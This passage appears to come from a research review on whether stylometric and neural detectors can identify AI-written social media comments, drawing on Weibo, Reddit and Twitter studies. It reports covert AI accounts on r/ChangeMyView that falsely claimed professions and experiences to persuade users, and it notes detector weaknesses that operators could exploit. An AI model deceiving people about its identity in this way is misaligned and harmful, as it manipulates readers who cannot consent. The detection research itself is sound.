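Hardly any of the texts in these studies resemble a typical comment. Two of the five genres that Shan and colleagues used come from Reddit, but one is answers on forums such as r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, for which the models were prompted to write more than 200 words, and the other is short stories from r/WritingPrompts. The team cautions that its results may not extend to conversational writing.

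A rough calculation shows how much the length could matter. Suppose that a typical text in the experiment has 250 words, and that the spread of scores within each class comes entirely from chance variation, which grows as texts get shorter. For a 40-word comment, the gap between the classes would then shrink, relative to the spread, to √(40/250), or 0.4 of its former size. If scores follow bell curves, an accuracy of 91.7% becomes

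$$\Phi\left(0.4 \times 1.39\right) \approx 71\%$$

and the 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B becomes about 63%.

Part of the spread comes from lasting differences between writers, which do not grow as texts get shorter, so these estimates are probably too low on that account. However, nearly all the words in a 40-word comment are different whoever wrote it, which narrows the gap in type-token ratio and biases the estimates upward. The experiments on short texts gave slightly better results than the calculation. Kumarage and colleagues' style measures classified single tweets correctly 77.1% of the time, and Trokhymovych and colleagues' AUROC of 0.858 on short messages corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%. Both used measures that Shan and colleagues did not, which may have helped.

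The results on long texts are more relevant to whole accounts than to single comments. Six or seven 40-word comments contain about as many words as one of the Reddit answers, so a classifier that works on those answers might do almost as well on that many comments pooled together. It would first need training on pooled comments, because separate replies change topic and so repeat fewer content words than a single answer of the same length. Without that training, a classifier that treats a high type-token ratio as a sign of machine writing would flag many human commenters.

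## Comments from bots running on real platforms

In almost all experiments so far, researchers generated the machine text themselves, so they knew which comments a model had written. On a real platform, the operator chooses the model and the prompt, and usually hides both. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, is a partial exception because the company discloses a list of accounts that run on language models. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo*, used that list to test a stylometric classifier on comments those accounts had posted.

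### Disclosed bots on Weibo

Li and Zhang searched posts from January to December 2024 for the names of the disclosed bots. They dropped posts by suspicious accounts, such as those that interacted with bots unusually often, and collected the comments under the remaining 212,905 posts. This gave them 463,382 comments, including 46,021 by the bots. They left out replies to other comments so that people's reactions to a bot would not affect the results.

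The bots comment either when a user summons them by mentioning them in a post, or unprompted on a post that has nothing to do with them. For training and testing, the researchers drew 18,337 comments of each kind and paired them with about as many human ones.

They then computed 34 measures for each comment. Ten describe its length and structure, such as the number of characters and the average words per sentence. Five count kinds of words, including function words, negations and the particles that convey tone at the end of a Chinese sentence. Four concern readability, such as spelling errors and rare characters. Seven cover symbols, including punctuation, emojis and mentions of other users. Eight cover emotion, with separate counts for words expressing affection, anger, surprise and other feelings. None of the 34 measures lexical richness, so the classifier doesn't depend on the type-token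 ratio, which was very important in Shan and colleagues' work on longer texts.

The classifier converts each measure to a z-score and passes all 34 to a small neural network. The network's first step, called self-attention, adjusts the weight of each measure according to the values of the others. A lack of spelling errors, for example, can then count for more in a long comment than in a short one, which a plain weighted sum can't do. It is still a stylometric classifier, since the network receives only the 34 numbers and never the text. The main results on held-back comments were:

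| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Word frequencies | 56.9% | 95.8% | 14.4% | 0.250 |
| Weighted sum | Word frequencies | 70.8% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 0.661 |
| Network without self-attention | 34 measures | 90.6% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 0.907 |
| Network with self-attention | 34 measures | 91.7% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 0.918 |
| RoBERTa, a neural detector | Full text | 93.1% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 0.934 |

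The style measures came within two points of the neural detector, and a network using them trained in 31 seconds, compared with 663 for the detector. More than 70% of the comments were 60 characters or shorter, so this is the best result for stylometry on short comments from real bots.

The comparison with the simple methods at the top of the table may overstate the value of the style measures. Those methods received word frequencies instead of the 34 measures, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many comments. This reduces the influence of function words, on which stylometry has relied since Mosteller and Wallace. Li and Zhang did not run a weighted sum on the 34 measures, so the table does not show how much of the 20-point gain in accuracy comes from the measures and how much from the network. Self-attention contributed only about one point.

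### What gave the bots away

The bots' comments were generally longer than people's, contained more function words and had fewer errors. Most human comments had no errors either, but a separate group had many, which may reflect deliberate slang. Human comments fell into three clusters by punctuation (none, normal and excessive), while the bots' comments stayed close to normal. The bots also used far more words of affection, such as "love" and "appreciate". Their most frequent words included "think", "absolutely" and "definitely", whereas people's included mentions of other users and emojis.

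The network gave the most weight to affection, happiness and surprise, then to the measures of length, and less to symbols. In the English tweets that Kumarage and colleagues studied, however, punctuation was among the most useful measures. Li and Zhang suggest that punctuation habits differ between Chinese and Western platforms. These rankings are rough, because a measure's attention weight shows how heavily the network relies on it, not how much accuracy would fall without it.

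The affectionate language probably comes partly from the product's design. According to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024), Weibo's official bot tends to congratulate users on happy news and compliment their selfies. An operator who wanted angry or bored comments would ask for those instead. Length is a similar problem, because the researchers did not match the bot and human comments for length and an operator can easily request shorter ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues did ask for matching lengths, and the gap between their stylometric classifier and the best neural detector was much wider.

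### Which bots the classifier missed

The classifier missed 5.3% of the comments by summoned bots and 11.9% of the unprompted ones. Summoned bots often perform a fixed task. When a user asked which Weibo friend suited them best, two bot comments each named a friend, praised the match and urged the user to get in touch. Unprompted comments have no such template. For example, under a post asking why bonds between people end so suddenly, a bot wrote that life is like a bus ride, with passengers getting on and off.

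Covert bots mostly comment uninvited, so 11.9% is the more relevant figure. The figure for covert bots is probably higher, because Weibo's bots have no reason to hide.

Four types of bot had more than 100 comments in the test data:

| Type of bot | Accounts | Test comments | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services such as personality tests and account reviews | 4 | 1,789 | Highest |
| Weibo's official reply bots | 2 | 3,329 | In between |
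| Imitators of fictional characters | 90 | 1,123 | In between |
| Assistants that reply on a blogger's behalf | 115 | 117 | Lowest |

The blogger assistants are the closest to what a covert operator might run, since they use many accounts, each with its own style and few comments. Li and Zhang attribute the low recall to these personal settings. The classifier also had few examples to learn from, perhaps 470 if the assistants made up the same share of the training data as of the test data, so more examples might have helped.

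The table also shows that six accounts wrote about 70% of the bot comments in the test set, if that set is a fifth of the balanced collection, as the researchers describe. The researchers divided the collection by comment and apparently not by account, so the classifier had almost certainly trained on other comments by the same six accounts. The F1 of 0.918 therefore mostly measures how well it recognises bots it was trained on. Keeping whole accounts out of the training data, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did with users, would have shown how well it detects a new bot account.

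### The monthly results

Li and Zhang also scored the classifier separately for each month of 2024. Accuracy and F1 were lower early in the year and stable from July onwards, although several institutions were deploying upgraded bots. They conclude that style measures can be robust in practice but warn that the list of measures will need updating as models change.

The stable scores do not settle whether stylometry survives better models. The researchers appear to have divided the comments at random, so comments from every month went into both training and test data. If a bot switched to a new model in September, the classifier had already learned from some of its September comments. The scores then come from testing the classifier on the same generators it was trained on, and they don't show how a classifier trained in June would do in December.

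The stable scores are weak evidence about newer models, because the study does not track which model ran each bot or when it changed. If most of the busy accounts kept the same model all year, the scores would have stayed stable anyway. The researchers attribute the weaker scores in the early months to the classifier having few early comments to learn from.

The monthly samples may also have been small. The researchers included months with more than 50 comments, and with 50 comments an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about four points, so a modest decline could go unnoticed.

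A better design would train one classifier on comments from January to June and test it on comments from July to December. It would then train a second classifier on comments from July to December and test it on comments from other accounts in the same months. To link a change in accuracy to a change of model, researchers would also need records of which model each bot used.

### From a balanced test to a real mix of comments

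The classifier's precision of 91.1% suggests that about nine in ten flagged comments come from bots. That is true only of a test set in which bots wrote half the comments. The false positive rate follows from the published figures, because in a balanced set

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = 0.925 \times \frac{0.089}{0.911} \approx 0.090$$

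The classifier therefore flags about 9% of human comments. Bots wrote 46,021 of the 463,382 comments in the full collection, or 9.9%. At the same error rates, the classifier would produce:

| | Comments collected | Flagged as machine |
|---|---|---|
| Written by bots | 46,021 | about 42,600 |
| Written by people | 417,361 | about 37,700 |

Only about 53% of the flagged comments would come from bots. RoBERTa has a higher F1, but its precision would be slightly lower, at about 50%, because it flags about 10.5% of human comments.

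Across Weibo as a whole, bots probably wrote even less than 53% of the comments that would be flagged. Li and Zhang found the posts they studied by searching for bot names, so bots are likely to be more common under those posts than elsewhere. If bots wrote 1% of all comments, they would have written only about 9% of the flagged ones.

Moderators could choose a stricter cut-off. If bots write 9.9% of comments, the false positive rate would have to fall from 9% to about 1% for nine out of ten flagged comments to come from bots. This would lower recall, by an amount the researchers do not report. Combining several comments by the same account would help, but the blogger assistants averaged only one test comment each.

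### Bots that gave themselves away

Weibo's list supplies reliable labels, but only for bots that the platform chose to disclose. Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter accounts, gets closer to malicious use. Its makers identified AI-powered bots by posts in which the bots had accidentally revealed what they were. Trokhymovych and colleagues used this collection to test detectors that they had trained on their own imitations of Reddit and Telegram users. The AUROCs were:

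| Detector | Single message, own data | Single message, real bots | Whole account, own data | Whole account, real bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric classifier | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.960 | 0.907 |
| RoBERTa-based neural detector | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.993 | 0.972 |
| Binoculars, not trained on this data | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.754 | 0.688 |

On single messages by real bots, the stylometric classifier did only a little better than guessing. The drop in performance more likely comes from the change of platform, generator and purpose between training and testing than from real bots writing more like people than the imitations did. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the Fox8-23 bots date from before AI text reached its current quality and were fairly easy to spot. The labels may also contribute, because they apply to whole accounts, and a bot account may have posted some messages that no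 language model wrote.

Averaging scores by account raised the stylometric AUROC on real bots from 0.602 to 0.907, so the measures still picked up a weak but consistent difference in each message. A neural detector reached about 0.97 with only 20 messages per account.

Bots that reveal themselves by mistake are a biased sample. Careful operators remove such mistakes, so a collection of these bots probably contains few that would be hard to catch.

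### A covert experiment with true labels

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView to see whether they could change people's minds, which was closer to what a careful bot operator would do. Reddit later banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The forum's moderators then published the accounts' comments with Reddit's permission.

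Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed this archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the comments for some conditions, and another condition used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, a language model chose one through a tournament, and the system posted it after a random delay. In some conditions, the prompts used the user's likely age, gender, ethnicity and politics, inferred from earlier posts.

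Jaidka and Ahmed studied persuasion and did not test a detector. They found that 43% of the AI comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a personal experience, and 75% appealed to outside sources. Compared with human counterarguments from the same forum, the AI comments made more claims to authority, were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience. Stylometric measures would pick up these features of argument only through side effects such as longer words.

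The archive would still suit a stylometric test unusually well, because the accounts were covert, the comments are known to be machine-generated, and one condition used fine-tuning. The accounts averaged about 46 comments each, and the median comment had 226 words, so a typical account has roughly 10,000 words, enough even for methods designed for novels. But the public archive does not show which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to compare the models. Comments of 226 words are also far longer than most replies, and the tournament chose the most persuasive candidate, which may not be the most typical.

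This source of labels is unlikely to grow, because other researchers would have to deceive users in the same way or persuade a platform to release its records of removed bots.

### Uncertain human labels

The "human" label can also be wrong. In the Weibo data, it covers every comment that a disclosed bot did not write, so it can include comments from undisclosed bots and from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their Telegram messages, which they downloaded in April 2025. Their Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, so no modern language model wrote them.

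Using old comments solves this problem, but if all the human comments are from 2018 and all the machine ones from 2026, a classifier can learn to recognise the year from slang, news and changes in the platform. Researchers can check for this with a collection that spans both periods. *RedNote-Vibe* (2025) covers five years of posts on Xiaohongshu, another Chinese platform, from before language models to July 2025. The earliest posts are too old to contain modern AI text, but the dates can't show which of the later posts a model wrote.

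### When a detector supplies the labels

Researchers studying AI comments at scale often use a detector to identify them. The first large study of machine text on Reddit covers 51 communities from 2022 to 2024 and uses Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training. Fast-DetectGPT measures how closely a text's words match those a language model would be likely to produce.

The researchers counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector scored it at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, machine text was rare overall but reached 9% of comments in some communities in some months. It was more common in technical and support communities. About 2% of active users posted all of it, and it made up between 10% and 40% of those users' comments. The amount rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimate, so the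 true share could be considerably higher.

The researchers then compared the comments that the detector had flagged as AI with the rest. The flagged comments were longer and more repetitive, and they expressed more support and appreciation but less sense of shared experience. These differences are not a reliable description of how AI writes on Reddit, because they depend on which comments the detector flagged. Fast-DetectGPT looks for predictable wording, and predictable text tends to be repetitive, so the detection method itself accounts for part of the result.

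Suppose a model wrote 1,000 comments in a collection and a detector catches the 300 most predictable. The other 700 are then labeled human. A stylometric classifier trained on these labels could reproduce them perfectly and still miss 70% of the machine comments. Its accuracy would show how well it agrees with the detector.

The circularity also means that the Reddit data could look stable even if AI comments were becoming harder to detect. If newer models wrote less predictable comments, Fast-DetectGPT would catch fewer of them. The comments it still caught would look as machine-like as before, and the measured share of AI comments would level off or fall.

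*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* tested Fast-DetectGPT on replies that four models had written to real Reddit posts. The AUROC was 0.794 for GPT-4o but between 0.55 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. On posts by the same four models, it was between 0.875 and 0.966. A detector that does little better than chance on comments from most models cannot supply a fair sample of machine comments.

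False alarms are possible too. In r/teenagers, Fast-DetectGPT flagged some repetitive, unpunctuated comments from before ChatGPT's release. The researchers suspect that early text generators wrote them, but a teenager who typed the same phrase over and over might get the same score.

The finding about warmth is more credible than the others because it agrees with the Weibo study, which used labels from the platform instead of a detector. Both results may still mainly reflect how chatbots write by default.

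### Estimating a share without judging single comments

A classifier that is often wrong about single comments can still help to estimate how many comments are machine-written. If π is the true share of machine comments, the share that a classifier flags is the sum of its correct and false alarms, and rearranging gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

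In the Weibo example, the classifier flags 17.3% of the collection. The formula gives (0.173 − 0.090)/(0.925 − 0.090), or 9.9%, which is the correct share even though nearly half of the flags are wrong. However, the estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the classifier flagged 8% of human comments instead of 9%, the true share would be 11%. An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate thus shifts the estimate by about one point, which is as large as the share itself on a platform where bots write 1% of comments.

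*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* uses a related method that needs no cut-off. It compares how average detector scores changed between 2021–22, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and 2024–25 in advice communities, where people might be pasting in AI answers, and in hobby communities, where that is less likely. A constant bias in the detector affects both periods equally and cancels out. Dividing the change in average score by the gap between known machine text and human text gives the change in the share of machine text. For example, the average score of posts in advice communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities, and GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 above human ones, so the share of machine text rose by about 2.1 percentage points more in the advice communities.

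For comments, the method found no increase in advice communities relative to hobby ones. With the Binoculars detector, the change was −0.5 points (confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2). Because the method compares the two groups, it would miss an equal rise in both. It would also miss most replies by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, which neither detector could separate well from human comments.

The comparison was necessary because the average raw score for posts fell in every group between the two periods, making Reddit's posts appear more human after ChatGPT's release. Something else about the posts must have changed, and in a simple before-and-after study that change would have looked like a fall in AI use.

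This study also left out short comments, scoring only texts of at least 200 characters. That excluded more than half of the comments in advice communities and nearly three-quarters of those in hobby communities. Most estimates of how much AI text platforms contain therefore omit replies of the usual length.

404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam Browsing Data Suggests* reports that posts on LinkedIn and Reddit were far more likely to be AI-generated than the comments under them, based on data from users of the detector Pangram's browser extension. If that is right, the share of AI-generated comments is low and the base-rate problem is severe. But these labels also came from a detector, and the rate may be lower for comments partly because AI-generated comments are harder to detect.

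### Telling people's accounts apart

Authorship attribution could show which accounts share an operator, so that a platform could pool their comments. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2026) measured how well attribution works on ordinary Reddit users and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

They collected users who stated their native language, gender or birth year in a label beside their username. For each user, the classifier learned from about 5,000 words of older comments and then had to attribute newer ones. It used up to 3,000 frequencies of character, word and grammar sequences, plus a few measures such as Yule's K and the type-token ratio, in a weighted sum. Accuracy for single comments was roughly:

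| Candidate authors | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 80–89% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 76–82% |
| 16 | 6% | 67–76% |

People's styles on Reddit are therefore distinctive enough to identify them among a small number of candidates. But a real platform has millions of candidates, and every comment in this test had at least 128 words. When Wyss and Overdorf lowered the minimum to 64 words with eight candidates, accuracy ranged from no better than guessing to 81%, depending on who the candidates were.

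The study found no group for which the classifier was less accurate when the true author was among the candidates. Accuracy did not depend on the mix of candidates, and error rates were similar for women, men, transgender users, older and younger people, and native and non-native speakers of English. However, users needed about 6,280 words of long English comments to qualify, so the sample consists of active, mostly fluent writers. The test does not show how well the classifier works for people who post rarely or struggle with English.

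When the researchers removed the true author from the candidates, the classifier had to attribute the comment to someone else, and it tended to choose a person with the same background. It was more likely to attribute a woman's comment to another woman, and a Generation Z member's comment to someone else of that generation. This tendency was most consistent with 16 candidates, and it was stronger for non-native speakers when they all had the same first language. If a moderator used this method to find the owner of an abusive account and the real owner was not among the suspects, the moderator would tend to blame people with a similar background.

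A human-or-machine classifier also has to choose from a fixed list, which has only two options. If its human examples include no one who writes in a certain way, it may label people who do as machines because their writing is closer to the machine examples.

People's writing style also varies by setting. The same user may write formally in a history forum and combatively in a political one, and Wyss and Overdorf believe that such shifts cause most errors when the true author is among the candidates. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) also finds that individual style is fluid, and advises against using authorship tests in high-stakes cases without significant human oversight.

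Attribution could link bot accounts that share a model, since Roytburg and Ippolito found that a model's word patterns persist across its personas. But many unrelated people use the same few chatbots, so grouping accounts by style might put one operator's bots together with ordinary users who ask the same model to polish their comments. The platform would need other evidence, such as posting times or login locations, to separate them.
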